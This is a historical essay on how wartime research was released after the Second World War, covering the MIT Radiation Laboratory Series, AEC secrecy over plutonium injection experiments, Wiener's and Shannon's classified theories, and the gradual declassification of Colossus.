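Isidor Rabi, the laboratory's associate director, proposed the series in the autumn of 1944, when the war in Europe seemed nearly over. The first outlines covered only the theory and basic techniques of microwaves, the very short radio waves its radar sets used. According to Robert Buderi, a historian of radar, Rabi thought that some of these subjects had advanced as much in five years as they normally would in twenty, and he feared that once the laboratory's staff went home, only Bell Telephone Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, would still have all this knowledge.

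That winter's heavy fighting in Europe stopped the planning. Some of the staff told Rabi that it was wrong to spend effort on books while the war went on. Ridenour became editor-in-chief in May 1945 and started work around 1 June, but progress was slow because most of the scientists cared more about finishing their technical work than describing it. After Japan surrendered, the laboratory wound up its projects, and many of their staff joined Ridenour's Office of Publications.

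Vannevar Bush wrote in his foreword to the last volume that a scientist's notebook records failures as well as successes so that others do not repeat them, and he hoped a full record would do the same for later military research. Lee DuBridge, the laboratory's director, had written in the foreword to the earlier volumes that the material might be of great value to science and engineering, and that it seemed most important to publish it "as soon as security permitted".

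The laboratory closed at the end of 1945, when the outlines were largely complete and the writing was well under way. OSRD set aside $500,000 to keep the Office of Publications going for another six months. Ridenour's staff estimated that they would need about 75 typists, 100 draftsmen and a ton and a half of copy paper, which proved surprisingly accurate. They also wrote their own style manual because they could find no suitable one for technical books.

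Ridenour's team collected work from well beyond the laboratory. The British Air Commission lent him B. V. Bowden, who obtained British documents, wrote some of the text and made sure the series covered important British results. Engineers from Bell Telephone Laboratories read manuscripts and corrected mistakes and omissions. Bell's managers were very helpful, even though Rabi may have wanted to break Bell's hold on the subject.

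Scientists who stayed to write often postponed fellowships, professorships or jobs in industry. Many still had unfinished chapters when the money ran out in mid-1946, and they completed them unpaid in their spare time. This partly explains why the series took years to publish. McGraw-Hill published five volumes in 1947 and fifteen in 1948, but the last technical volume did not appear until 22 March 1951, and the index followed in 1953.

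### A commercial publisher for government research

Ridenour found the publishing arrangements far more troublesome than the writing, because nobody had done anything similar before. OSRD was a federal agency, so any arrangement needed approval from the Government Printing Office, which decided that a commercial publisher would do the job fastest. Three publishers made proposals, and McGraw-Hill's was the most favourable to the government.

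The contract required an author who could promise to deliver the manuscripts. MIT had run the laboratory, so it became the legal author of books that hundreds of other people were writing. Those people were leaving for jobs all over the country, and MIT could rely only on their good faith. Ridenour thought the negotiations could easily have collapsed at this point. He credited James Killian, MIT's vice-president, and Curtis Benjamin of McGraw-Hill with saving them, and the two sides signed on 14 November 1945.

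McGraw-Hill paid for typesetting, printing and binding. Since taxpayers had paid for the writing, the royalties that would normally go to authors went to the US Treasury. The publisher also agreed to keep its copyright on each volume for only ten years. Anyone could reprint the Smyth Report immediately, but it was much cheaper to produce. A publisher with no exclusive rights would have had little reason to typeset 27 volumes full of equations and circuit diagrams.

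*The Radiation Laboratory Series* (1951), a Physics Today notice marking the last technical volume, reports that the series ran to more than 16,000 pages and had sold over 150,000 copies, an average of about 5,500 per volume. These were large sales for specialised engineering texts. The Smyth Report, a single book, sold almost as many copies as the whole series, so the radar series certainly had fewer readers, many of whom presumably bought several volumes each.

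McGraw-Hill, the publisher, estimated that the arrangement had saved the government about $260,000 compared with issuing the same material as official reports. The royalties, which are easier to check, had brought the Treasury $132,367 by January 1953, about a quarter of the $500,000. Ridenour thought the Treasury might eventually recover the whole direct cost of preparing the manuscripts.

He was probably too hopeful. Total royalties had passed $80,000 by the spring of 1951, so the Treasury was receiving roughly $30,000 a year. At that rate it would not have received the rest until about 1965, but most of the copyrights expired in 1957 and 1958. OSRD had not paid for the books as an investment, though, and even without royalties, the cost was tiny compared with the value of the equipment industry had built from the laboratory's work.

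### Clearing the outlines before the chapters

Each volume needed two clearances, one for military security and one for patents. The government had declassified much technical material by the end of 1945, but the authors still needed formal permission to publish. The Army, the Navy and the Army Air Forces appointed a joint committee for this series alone. Ridenour listed eight members, nearly all of them mid-ranking officers.

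While the editors were settling the outlines, the committee met with them to review every entry that might cover secret material. Together they either struck out the entry or established that its topic was unclassified. When the manuscripts were ready, the same committee read them to check whether the authors had kept to those decisions. Ridenour wrote that security clearance was "usually troublesome" but had caused very little difficulty this time.

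The method worked well because the committee had already decided which topics were safe by the time a manuscript arrived, so it only had to check that the text stayed within them. It also did not need to consult the three services again, because all three had taken part in the first decision. If the committee rejected a topic at the outline stage, the author had no finished chapter to defend.

Smyth had worked in the opposite order, writing a full draft before the cuts were made. The reviewers of atomic research had their guide from the start, but the documents they applied it to had not been written for publication.

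Clearing outlines probably would not have worked as well for the bomb. An outline shows which topics a book covers but not which facts it will include. Groves worried about one sentence in the Smyth Report, on the poisoning of the Hanford reactors, that no outline would have contained. Radar was also much less secret by 1945. Hundreds of companies had designed or made parts for it, and the three services had used the sets all over the world, so a committee that cleared a circuit by mistake would have done limited damage.

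Ridenour did not name any of the entries the committee struck out. In May 1946 the journal *Nature* announced 29 technical titles, two more than McGraw-Hill published, but the editors may simply have merged or abandoned two books. DuBridge wrote that the authors also left out much of the development of components for lack of space, even though it filled most of the series.

The second clearance protected the government's patents. A careless statement about who had invented a device, or when, could have helped someone challenge one of them. Captain R. A. Lavender, OSRD's main patent adviser, helped set up the review, and John Batchelor did most of the reading. Technical authors could usually satisfy him without losing much, because they could explain how a circuit worked without saying who thought of it first.

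### What OSRD kept for authorised readers

The series was part of a larger plan in which OSRD published its wartime work in several forms, and the form determined who could read it. Anyone could read the popular accounts, such as the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Radar*, which explained how radar worked and how the services had used it against submarines and aircraft. The histories of OSRD and the technical monographs, including the Radiation Laboratory Series, were also on sale to the public. Only authorised readers could see the summary technical reports.

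These summary reports ran to about seventy volumes, arranged by the divisions of the NDRC that had done the work. People who wanted a copy had to apply to the War or Navy Department, which distributed them. OSRD had also microfilmed the many underlying reports from contractors for the same readers. Meanwhile, the Publication Board and other agencies released many individual reports to libraries as the services declassified them. The Library of Congress (2010) counts more than 40,000 OSRD reports on paper in its collection, along with 68 bound volumes of the summary reports.

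In a foreword to the summary reports, Bush and NDRC chairman James Conant explained why some wartime research appeared mainly in public monographs and some in restricted volumes. Radar was of wide interest and officials had released much of the information about it, so most of the account went into the monographs, and the summary reports did not repeat it. Underwater warfare was still largely classified, so nearly everything about it went into more than twenty restricted volumes. Radar had only three summary volumes, and Bush and Conant warned readers not to judge a division's work by the number it produced.

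The first of these, which the National Defense Research Committee printed in 1946, contains a short history of the radar programme, descriptions of selected projects and a list of contracts. The second is a textbook on military airborne radar for officers and engineers, with details of bombing, interception and fire control. The third is a bibliography of about 2,000 technical reports and also contains an abstract of every book in the public series.

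The first volume also has about forty pages on HARP, a new radar-absorbing material that the public series left out. The laboratory had developed it for camouflage and identification systems. One chapter is on resonant layers, whose thickness suits the wavelength of the radar, so that the waves reflected from the front of the coating and from the metal behind it largely cancel each other. Alfred Loomis, who headed the radar division, wrote that the article was not in the Radiation Laboratory Series "for security reasons".

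HARP is the clearest known case of a topic that security kept out of the series. Publishing it might have taught an enemy to hide from radar, whereas the material on magnetrons, the tubes that produced the laboratory's microwaves, taught an enemy to build a kind of radar that many engineers already understood. The committee could also leave HARP out without losing the record of it, because researchers on the project could still write up their results in OSRD's restricted volumes for colleagues with access.

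However, the restricted volumes also kept harmless chapters from readers without access. A notice at the front of the radar volume states that the whole book was classified Secret because some of its chapters were, although others had a lower classification or none. The committee for the public series avoided this problem by removing the doubtful topics and releasing everything else.

The radar volume's declassification date is uncertain. A surviving copy has a handwritten change to "unclassified", but the date beside it is illegible. In February 1953 Bush still described the summary reports as available only to authorised persons. A year earlier, *A Catalog of Reports* (Weiss and White, 1952) had listed another division's summary volume, on radio fuzes for bombs and rockets, as Secret. Officials declassified that catalogue under a memorandum of 2 August 1960. The same memorandum may have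 covered the radar volumes, though this is only a reasonable guess. If so, HARP stayed secret for about fourteen years after the public series could have included it.

### Three volumes and one radar set

*MIT Radiation Laboratory Series* (Knight, 2013) lists each volume's chapters and authors, which gives a good idea of how much the committee allowed into print. Three of the books, on whole radar systems, crystals and automatic control, cover different parts of the problem of finding a distant aircraft and keeping an antenna pointed at it.

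*Radar System Engineering* (1947), the first volume, begins with the general principles of radar and goes on to complete examples of system design. Its second chapter, by the physicist Edward Purcell, is about the radar equation, which gives the strength of an echo. In its usual form it is

S = P G² λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

Here S is the received power, P is the transmitted power and λ is the wavelength. G, the gain, measures how tightly the antenna concentrates its beam, σ is the target's effective size as a reflector, and R is the distance to the target. The distance appears to the fourth power because the wave spreads out twice, on its way to the target and on its way back. Doubling the range of a radar set therefore requires sixteen times as much power.

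The equation also shows why the laboratory worked on ever shorter wavelengths. An antenna of a given size has a gain proportional to 1/λ², and if everything else stays the same, so does the strength of the echo. Shortening the wavelength from 10 centimetres to 3 centimetres then makes the echo about eleven times as strong and increases the range by about 80 percent. In practice other factors changed too, because engineers had to invent new transmitters and receivers for each wavelength. Most of the other volumes are about those.

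Detecting weaker echoes also extends a radar's range, and much of the work in *Crystal Rectifiers* (1948), by Henry Torrey and Charles Whitmer, was meant to make this possible. A crystal rectifier is a small piece of silicon or germanium with a fine metal wire touching it, and current passes through it easily in only one direction. An echo at a wavelength of 10 centimetres oscillates about three billion times a second, too fast for the amplifiers of the time to handle well. Engineers combined the echo in the crystal with a steady signal of a slightly different frequency. This produced a signal at the difference between the two frequencies, which was low enough to amplify.

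The crystal added electrical noise, which could drown out a faint echo. Halving the receiver's total noise increased the range by about 19 percent, as much as doubling the transmitter's power, and was often much cheaper. Torrey and Whitmer gave separate chapters to noise, manufacturing techniques and burnout. Burnout was a constant danger because the transmitter usually shared an antenna with the receiver, and a little of its powerful pulse could leak through and destroy the crystal. Another chapter covers germanium crystals that could withstand high voltages in the reverse direction. A group at Purdue University had done important work on these.

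*Theory of Servomechanisms* (1947), by Hubert James, Nathaniel Nichols and Ralph Phillips, covers the machinery that keeps the antenna pointed at its target. A servomechanism measures the difference between where the antenna points and where it should point, and drives a motor to reduce that difference. If the system amplifies this error by a factor now called G, the antenna moves G/(1 + G) times as far as the target. When G is large, this fraction is close to 1, so the antenna follows the target closely.

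But motors and circuits respond with a delay. At some frequency the correction arrives half a cycle late and pushes the antenna the wrong way. If G equals −1 at that frequency, the denominator is zero, and the antenna swings back and forth by itself. A large G also makes the antenna follow random fluctuations in the echo. The designer has to choose a system that tracks the aircraft closely without responding too much to this noise. *Theory of Servomechanisms* works through the problem with real equipment such as the SCR-584, the laboratory's successful radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns.

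The three books were advanced and up to date. They gave engineers the theory, the measurements and a good deal of practical advice on manufacture, the kind of detail that the censors had kept out of the Smyth Report.

### How much the books changed

The effect on control engineering is probably the best documented. Before the war, engineers in several industries used feedback but had different names and methods for it. Ivan Getting, who led the laboratory's fire-control work, joked in his introduction to *Theory of Servomechanisms* that practitioners found it almost as hard to agree on what a servo was as theologians did to agree on sin. Historians of control engineering such as Christopher Bissell and David Mindell rank the book among the most influential postwar texts, from which a generation of engineers learned a newly unified discipline.

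However, it was not the first such text. MIT's chronological list, *The First Dozen Control Books in English*, places it ninth, after books by engineers at MIT and Bell Telephone Laboratories. Bissell (1996) argues in *Textbooks and subtexts* that the control textbooks of the late 1940s together presented a single coherent view of the field. Control engineering would therefore have had textbooks without the series, but they would have lacked much of the Radiation Laboratory's experience with noisy signals.

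In microwave engineering, the series had less competition. Buderi calls it the occupational bible of at least a generation of physicists and engineers, and credits it with preventing a single corporate laboratory from keeping the knowledge to itself. John Pierce, who worked at that laboratory, Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave this claim some support in a 1948 review of four early volumes. He found material in the volume on klystrons, another type of microwave tube, that was unavailable elsewhere. He also complained that the books suffered from having many authors, who wrote to order and missed their deadline, and warned that the books could not be fully up to date.

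Some of the material remained useful for decades. A contributor to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022) recalls that his company tracked down a complete set for its library in the late 1980s. At first he did not see how books about vacuum tubes and mechanical computers could help engineers who worked with integrated circuits, but he and his colleagues found practical uses for them. This is one person's memory, but it is plausible, because waves in a metal pipe behave the same way whichever device produces them.

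The case for an effect on semiconductors is weaker than it looks, because *Crystal Rectifiers* came out in 1948, after Bell Telephone Laboratories had invented the transistor in December 1947. Wartime work on crystals had taught many scientists how to purify, etch and treat silicon and germanium. Bell's physicists already had this experience, which helped them invent the transistor without the book. Its readers were more likely to be people who wanted to enter the field afterwards, at universities and at companies that had not taken part in the research.

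The same difficulty arises with the whole series. When the laboratory closed, most of its staff took their knowledge back to universities or into industry. A new microwave group at a university might have learned its methods from a former staff member, from the books or from both. Unlike former staff, the books could reach people who had never met anyone from the laboratory, including those in other countries.

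### Bissell's political reading

The series was intended partly for foreign readers. OSRD bought about 400 copies of each volume. It meant about 250 for recipients of the radar summary reports and gave 125 to the Library of Congress for exchange with institutions abroad. McGraw-Hill also sold the series in other countries, so the committee that cleared the books must have known that any foreign government could buy a set.

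In a 2002 note published by MIT, Kent Lundberg quotes Bissell's view that the Radiation Laboratory Series was a "political statement" as well as a technological one. Bissell thought it announced that the United States would be the intellectual leader of postwar science and technology as well as an economic and political superpower. Lundberg agrees that the wish to share the laboratory's achievements was not the only motive.

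The scale of the series fits this reading. No laboratory needs 27 matching volumes to pass on its most useful results, and a country that gives its research away in that form appears confident of producing more. But Bissell's reading better describes how the books looked to the world than why anyone wrote them. Neither Ridenour nor DuBridge mentioned national prestige as a reason. Both stressed how much the laboratory owed to Britain, which had supplied the magnetron that made its radar possible, and Ridenour made a point of including British work. The first plan was also only for a few books on microwave theory. It grew after the war ended, when OSRD still had money and Ridenour had hundreds of people who could write.

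Wanting to impress other countries may still have made it easier for an official to approve the $500,000. Evidence for that would have to come from OSRD's files on its publications, because the people who wrote the books give no sign of it.

### Guerlac's history in loose pages

The series was much less informative about the people who did the work. Lundberg complains that the index leaves out the names of authors and laboratories, so historians cannot look up an individual's contributions. DuBridge dedicated the books to the "unnamed hundreds and thousands" of people behind them, whose story someone else was supposed to tell.

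Henry Guerlac, a historian of science, joined the laboratory in 1943 to write its history and had access to its staff and records. In 1946 Loomis wrote that the Boston publisher Little, Brown would bring the book out with the other OSRD histories, but it never did. Gale's *Science in World War II*, a modern collection, includes eight volumes of OSRD history, on subjects such as rockets, chemistry and military medicine, but nothing by Guerlac. His book appeared in 1987, in two volumes of more than 1,200 pages, forty years after he finished the draft.

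There are three possible reasons for the delay. DuBridge wrote in the 1953 index volume that "no mechanism for the publication" of the history was available. Skolnik, in *Detecting Radar's Development*, a review of the 1987 edition, wrote that some inventors stopped publication because they feared for their patent rights. The catalogue entry for the American Institute of Physics' *Radar in World War II* describes the text as "uncut (and now declassified)", which implies that at least part of it had been secret.

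Secrecy alone is not a convincing explanation. It could account for cuts, and Guerlac did prepare a shorter version, which survives with the draft, according to the American Institute of Physics' *History of radar in World War II*. But if secret passages had been the only obstacle, Little, Brown could have published that version in the late 1940s. Most of the technology was in the McGraw-Hill volumes by then. Skolnik also says that a few libraries had the history as loose pages before 1987, so it can hardly have been secret by then.

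The patent explanation fits better, although Skolnik gives no source for it. The technical volumes could leave out who had invented what, and Batchelor checked that they did, but Guerlac's subject was the order in which people had ideas. An inventor with a patent claim had good reason to fear a detailed official account that gave someone else an earlier date. If this is right, a few sentences were cut from the series and Guerlac's whole book was blocked because of concern about patents.

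DuBridge's remark is compatible with both of the others. A dispute over patents or secrecy would only have had to last until OSRD closed at the end of 1947, because after that no agency had the duty or the money to publish the history, even if nobody still objected. The American Institute of Physics lists the case files of OSRD's committee on publications from 1944 to 1947 among the agency's surviving records. Those files are the most likely place to find out who objected and why.

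## Which wartime findings came out late, in part or not at all?

Concern about patents probably kept Guerlac's history of radar out of print for forty years, even though most of the technology was already public. Similarly, officials at the Atomic Energy Commission held back some medical research because they feared lawsuits and the public's reaction.

The Tolman Committee had put medical research in the class for immediate release. Doctors and chemists in the Manhattan District had studied how radiation, uranium and plutonium harm the body and how much a worker could safely absorb. Their results were of little use to a bomb designer, but anyone who handled radioactive material needed them.

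### What doctors and the public could read

The 1995 report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) is the fullest account of what researchers published and what stayed secret. President Bill Clinton set up the committee in January 1994 to investigate federally funded experiments that had exposed people to radiation. Newspaper reports of these experiments startled most Americans in late 1993, but others pointed out that researchers had described them in medical journals, and sometimes in the popular press, when they did the work.

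Both reactions were partly justified. ACHRE found that since about 1950 officials had very rarely classified the existence of such research. In May 1955 the chairman of the commission's advisory committee on biology and medicine said that less than 5 percent of the commission's medical programme was classified. But two months earlier George LeRoy, a medical dean who advised the commission, had told a Senate subcommittee that a considerable amount of information had not reached doctors and scientists. Both statements could be true, because a small classified share can include important results and an unclassified report may sit unpublished in a laboratory's files.

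### Groves and the reports from Japan

In late August 1945 Japanese radio reported that people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still dying from the effects of the bombs. On 25 August Groves read one of these reports over the telephone to Lieutenant Colonel Rea of the Oak Ridge hospital, in a call transcribed in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum of Telephone conversations between General Groves and Lt. Col. Rea* (1945). The broadcast apparently blamed ultraviolet rays, which Rea called "kind of crazy", and Groves agreed. They were right about the ultraviolet rays, but they also dismissed the delayed deaths, which Rea attributed to ordinary burns.

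He also advised Groves to have "some big-wig" publish a denial, according to *General Groves and the Radiation 'Hoax'*, a critical blog post. Five days later, at Oak Ridge, Groves publicly called the Japanese reports propaganda and said the atomic bomb was "not an inhuman weapon". In September he took reporters to the New Mexico test site to show them how little radioactivity remained there.

Wellerstein's *Weekly Document General Groves Meets the Press 1945* (2012) describes a press conference, possibly Groves's first, at which reporters questioned him closely about radiation at Hiroshima. Newspapers had voluntarily censored themselves during the war, but he could no longer count on that.

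In November Groves told a Senate committee that there was no radioactive residue in either city. He said that nobody had suffered radiation injury except at the moment of the explosion, and that those who died later did so without undue suffering. "They say it is a very pleasant way to die," he added. The National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, quotes the testimony.

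It is hard to tell how much Groves was hiding in August. The National Security Archive thinks the reports confounded the project's leaders, and Wellerstein also believes they had expected few cases of radiation sickness. But Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's senior officer in the District, wrote in 1987, "We knew that there would be many deaths and injuries caused by the radiation." He was recalling events from more than forty years earlier, but if he was right, Groves probably knew better when he blamed propaganda. Ignorance is a much weaker excuse for the Senate testimony, because by then the District's own medical party had been to both cities.

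Groves could make these denials without classifying anything. They were arguably worse than the cuts in the Smyth Report, because its readers at least knew that the Army had left things out.

### The plutonium papers

Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors working with the project injected eighteen people with plutonium, six with uranium, five with polonium and at least one with americium, according to the Nuclear Museum. They did this at hospitals in Rochester, Oak Ridge, Chicago and San Francisco. The plutonium injections had a safety purpose. Doctors needed to know how quickly the body excreted plutonium so that they could estimate how much a person had absorbed from the amount in their excreta.

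ACHRE follows one of the resulting papers, *The Distribution and Excretion of Plutonium in Two Human Subjects*, through the declassification system. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, the District's former deputy medical director, recommended its release, arguing that it revealed nothing beyond what the declassification guide allowed. An officer of the new commission rejected the idea on 28 February 1947. The officer thought that the paper's "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public and that, unless someone had documented the patients' consent, the experimenters and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit".

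In March the head of the commission's medical division added another reason, that scientists outside the project couldn't get plutonium and so didn't need the paper. Some reviewers said the same about plutonium chemistry. This explains why few people would need the paper, but not why releasing it would do harm.

On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood turned the decision into a general rule. He wrote to H. A. Fidler, who ran declassification at Oak Ridge, that the commission did not want to release any document that "refers to experiments with humans and might have adverse effect on public opinion" or lead to lawsuits. Such documents should be classified Secret, except for papers on medical treatment with radioisotopes. Haywood asked Fidler to raise three papers from Restricted to Secret and to check whether copies had gone to the Department of Commerce, whose Office of Technical Services supplied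 declassified reports to the public.

The memorandum is genuine. *U.S. AEC document* (2012), a blog post, reproduces the text and its declassification stamp, and ACHRE cites the same memorandum by author, recipient and date. ACHRE concluded that the commission had kept the wartime experiments secret because of public opinion and possible lawsuits, "even where national security itself was not expressly invoked".

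At first the rule affected much more than the injections. Fidler noted in May that his staff were applying it to routine checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures, which were ordinary safety data. Colonel Cooney, another officer, told him that the rule covered only cases in which someone had deliberately put the material into a person's body. But in February 1948 Harold Hodge, the chief pharmacologist at Rochester, was still defending a chapter that he said contained no human experimentation "unless you would class measuring a man's height" as an experiment.

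In July 1947 Hoylande Young, the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, asked again about the paper on two human subjects and about a report on a patient in California. She said the directors of Argonne's biology and health divisions saw no danger to the national interest in releasing them. One of the directors had helped write the Chicago paper, so he was not a neutral judge. But the commission gave as its reason for refusing that doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment, which was unrelated to security.

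### Security, embarrassment and liability

Security review held up some medical papers. Fidler and a colleague explained in October 1947 that reviewers could not release papers containing nuclear constants for the heaviest elements or references to secret technical reports. Removing a number or a citation could often have solved that problem, but it could not have cleared a paper on plutonium injections, because officials objected to its subject.

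Albert Holland, the commission's acting medical adviser, mixed the two kinds of reason. In September 1947 he proposed classifying documents about "known medical or public health hazards" as Confidential. He would have left medical research unclassified only if, among other things, it would not cause "mass hysteria" or encourage claims against the commission. Some accident reports might well have revealed how a secret process worked, but a rule covering every known hazard would have kept warnings from the people in danger.

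Until at least April 1949, public relations and insurance officials read medical reports before the commission declassified them. The insurance branch worried that one report "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, although it could not predict any real damage. Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) reports, from other documents, that government doctors did not tell some Oak Ridge employees that they had illnesses probably caused by radiation. Officials also tried to keep secret a study that criticized the exposure standards for government workers, because they feared "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees".

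Classification guidelines at the time allowed the officials to protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security, so they were not clearly breaking the rules. ACHRE adds that some may have seen no difference between bad publicity and a threat to national security. In 1951 Truman issued an order that limited classification to national security, but officials reportedly still cited public relations in the early 1970s as a reason to withhold details of the injections.

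In the security cases, officials were worried about foreign governments, while in the plutonium cases they were worried about patients, lawyers and voters. This difference affects how long a secret is likely to last. A military secret loses most of its value once a rival discovers it, and the Tolman Committee expected to release more as time passed. Soviet progress did not reduce the risk of a lawsuit over the plutonium cases, so those secrets were likely to last longer.

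The commission's new ethical rules then became a reason for keeping the old experiments secret. In a letter in April 1947, its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that an experiment offer some hope of helping the patient, and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In a second letter in November, he asked for the patient's "informed consent in writing". All seventeen plutonium injections before these letters had met neither of the April conditions. The commission would declassify only experiments that met the conditions, so the worst cases stayed secret. It also barely distributed the rules, even to its own researchers.

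### When the withheld records appeared

In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and the Rochester doctors set out to write a definitive report on the plutonium injections. That August the commission's head of biology and medicine approved it as Confidential, with limited circulation, as Langham had asked. Its data became the basis for widespread plutonium safety procedures, but the workers who followed them could not check the evidence, because the public could not see the report until 1971. That year, at Patricia Durbin's urging, officials downgraded it to "Official Use Only", which allowed them to release it on request.

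The explanation for the secrecy took much longer to appear. In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* published articles about the people injected with plutonium, and on 7 December Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary promised to release records of the injections and other experiments. Her department declassified Haywood's memorandum on 22 February 1994, almost 47 years after he wrote it. The Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, on the government's response to the inquiry, says that agencies specifically declassified about 7,000 documents. Many of the other records they put online had never been classified and became public because someone had finally collected them.

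Some of these papers showed that earlier official statements were false. In 1950 a commission spokesman, Shelby Thompson, wrote in a letter that the commission had "never sponsored a medical research project" that experimented on people, although its own Isotopes Division had been advertising the success of its research on people. The letter became public in July 1994, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Official Denied Existence of Govt. Radiation Experiments* (1994).

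Records of research on mustard gas and lewisite, another chemical weapon, came out late, as radiation records did. The National Academies' *Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008) describes these studies as recently declassified and argues that such secrecy makes it difficult, if not impossible, to treat affected veterans properly. Partial release could also mislead readers. In September 1952 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the military to remove anything from published articles on biological or chemical warfare research that might connect them with its own work, so a doctor could read a finding without learning who had paid for it or why.

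### Wiener on prediction and Shannon on ciphers

Two wartime mathematical theories reached the public much more easily. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked with the engineer Julian Bigelow on anti-aircraft fire. A gunner has to aim at where an aircraft will be when the shell arrives, which means predicting its path from noisy observations. In 1942 Wiener wrote a general theory of such predictions for a section of the NDRC, and about 300 copies circulated as a classified report. Library catalogues record this origin in their entries for *Extrapolation, interpolation, and smoothing of stationary time series, with engineering applications* (1964), the paperback edition of the later book.

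The idea is easiest to see for observations made at regular intervals. Suppose that x(n) is the latest value, measured from the long-run average, and that the statistical pattern does not change over time. A prediction from the last p values has the form

x̂(n+1) = a₁x(n) + a₂x(n−1) + … + aₚx(n−p+1)

The best weights are those that make the average squared error as small as possible. At that point the error has no remaining correlation with any of the past values, because otherwise a different set of weights could use the correlation to improve the prediction. This condition gives p equations, one for each j from 1 to p:

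r(j) = a₁r(j−1) + a₂r(j−2) + … + aₚr(j−p)

Here r(k) is the average product of two values k steps apart. When the prediction uses only one past value, a₁ is r(1)/r(0). If that ratio is 0.9, the best prediction is 0.9 times the latest value.

Wiener worked in continuous time, which makes the mathematics much harder. In 1947 Norman Levinson showed in print that the discrete version needs only least squares, the ordinary method for fitting a line to data, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain. The Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had published a closely related theory in 1941. So by the time Wiener's book appeared in 1949, secrecy could have protected very little. The theory had also been of little use against aircraft. An official who introduced Wiener's later wartime reports conceded that the applications Wiener had tried were of no practical importance, but expected the general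 theory to have other uses.

History of Information's *Norbert Weiner Formulates Communication Theory as a Statistical Problem* quotes Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, crediting Wiener with "the first clear-cut formulation of communication theory as a statistical problem".

Shannon had written a classified report of his own. *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (1945) bears the date 1 September 1945, the marking Confidential and a warning under the espionage laws. In it he asked how much of a coded message an enemy must intercept before only one solution is possible. In modern notation the answer is roughly

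n = H/D

where H is the uncertainty about the key and D is the redundancy of the language per letter, both in bits. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, so H is about 88 bits. If English has about 3.2 bits of redundancy per letter, 28 letters are enough. With fewer, several sensible messages may fit the same code, and even unlimited time will not show which is right.

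A revised version of Shannon's classified wartime report on cryptography came out in 1949 as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a year after his paper on communication in general. It was probably easier to release because the theory describes the limits of any cipher, so publishing it did not reveal which ciphers the United States used or could break.

The order of publication misled later readers. Diffie (2015), himself a cryptographer, writes that people assume Shannon developed information theory first and then applied it to codes, but that both papers grew out of the classified report. The dates support him only in part, because they show that Shannon wrote up the cryptography first but not which idea came to him first.

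### Colossus and what it was for

Britain kept Colossus, an early electronic computer used for codebreaking, secret for far longer. A team under the engineer Tommy Flowers had it in place at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, by December 1943. Codebreakers used it to read messages from Hitler and the German High Command. Three of them described the work and the machine in detail in *General Report on Tunny* (Good, Michie and Timms, 1945). Tunny was the British name for the German cipher. Britain kept the report secret until the middle of 2000.

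In 1972 the British computer scientist Brian Randell asked the prime minister, Edward Heath, to release information about Colossus. Heath refused because the wartime operation "still has important current implications", as quoted in the BBC's *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus*. His officials were already considering the question. The Cabinet Office file on releasing information about wartime computers, listed in The National Archives' *Colossus computer*, begins in July 1970.

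Two years after Heath's refusal, a former officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*, a book about British codebreaking. The publicity led Randell to try again, according to *The First Public Discussion of the Secret Colossus Project* (Williams, 2018). In 1975 the government released some photographs and a one-page description, as Times Higher Education recounts, and let Randell interview the people who had built Colossus.

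Randell could describe Colossus as a computer in his 1976 conference paper, but officials asked him not to imply that it was a codebreaking machine, he told Computer Weekly for *One man's mission to uncover a WWII decryption machine*. A BBC television series disclosed its purpose the following year. Randell had found it very difficult even to establish a chronology, so he urged the government to commission a report while the participants were alive, even if it had to stay secret indefinitely.

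Colossus was declassified so gradually that people still disagree about when it happened. Computer Weekly dates it to 2003, three years after the main technical report came out. In January 2024 GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, released more images and a 1943 progress report, which The Record reproduced. The press release claimed that the machine's existence had become known only in the early 2000s. This puzzled a member of a historians' mailing list, because people had known about the machine since the 1970s, and Randell (2024) replied with a link to one of his papers.

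Colossus and Shannon's memorandum date from the same few years and both concern codes, but the details of Colossus revealed much more about practice, including which kind of cipher Britain had broken and how. Another government using similar cipher machines could have learned that its own messages were unsafe. That risk would explain why officials disclosed the computer before its purpose, and its purpose before the methods, although Heath never said which implications he had in mind.

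### Comparing the delays

The table puts these cases beside several from the atomic and radar programmes.

| Case | Work | Release | Who decided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation Laboratory Series | 1940–45 | 1947–53 | Joint committee of the armed services | HARP; most of the credit for inventions |
| Shannon's theory of ciphers | 1945 | 1949 | Unclear | Unclear; Shannon revised the text |
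| Wiener's theory of prediction | 1942 | 1949 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Implosion | 1943–45 | 1951 | US government | Detailed weapon designs |
| Report on plutonium injections | 1945–50 | 1971, on request | Atomic Energy Commission | The commission's reasons for secrecy |
| Colossus | 1943–45 | 1975 | Cabinet Office | Its purpose and the codebreaking methods |
| Guerlac's history of radar | 1943–47 | 1987 | Unclear | Apparently nothing |
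| Haywood's memorandum | 1947 | 1994 | Department of Energy | The names of the three papers |
| *General Report on Tunny* | 1945 | 2000 | British government | Apparently nothing |
| Barriers for gaseous diffusion | 1940s | Mostly still secret in 2017 | Atomic Energy Commission and its successors | How to make them |

Most of the technical work released within about eight years had an obvious civilian use and a profession ready for it. Radio engineers wanted the radar books, and telephone engineers could use Wiener's and Shannon's work. The original need for secrecy had also largely ended with the war. The exception was implosion, which the government released early because prosecutors needed it in court.

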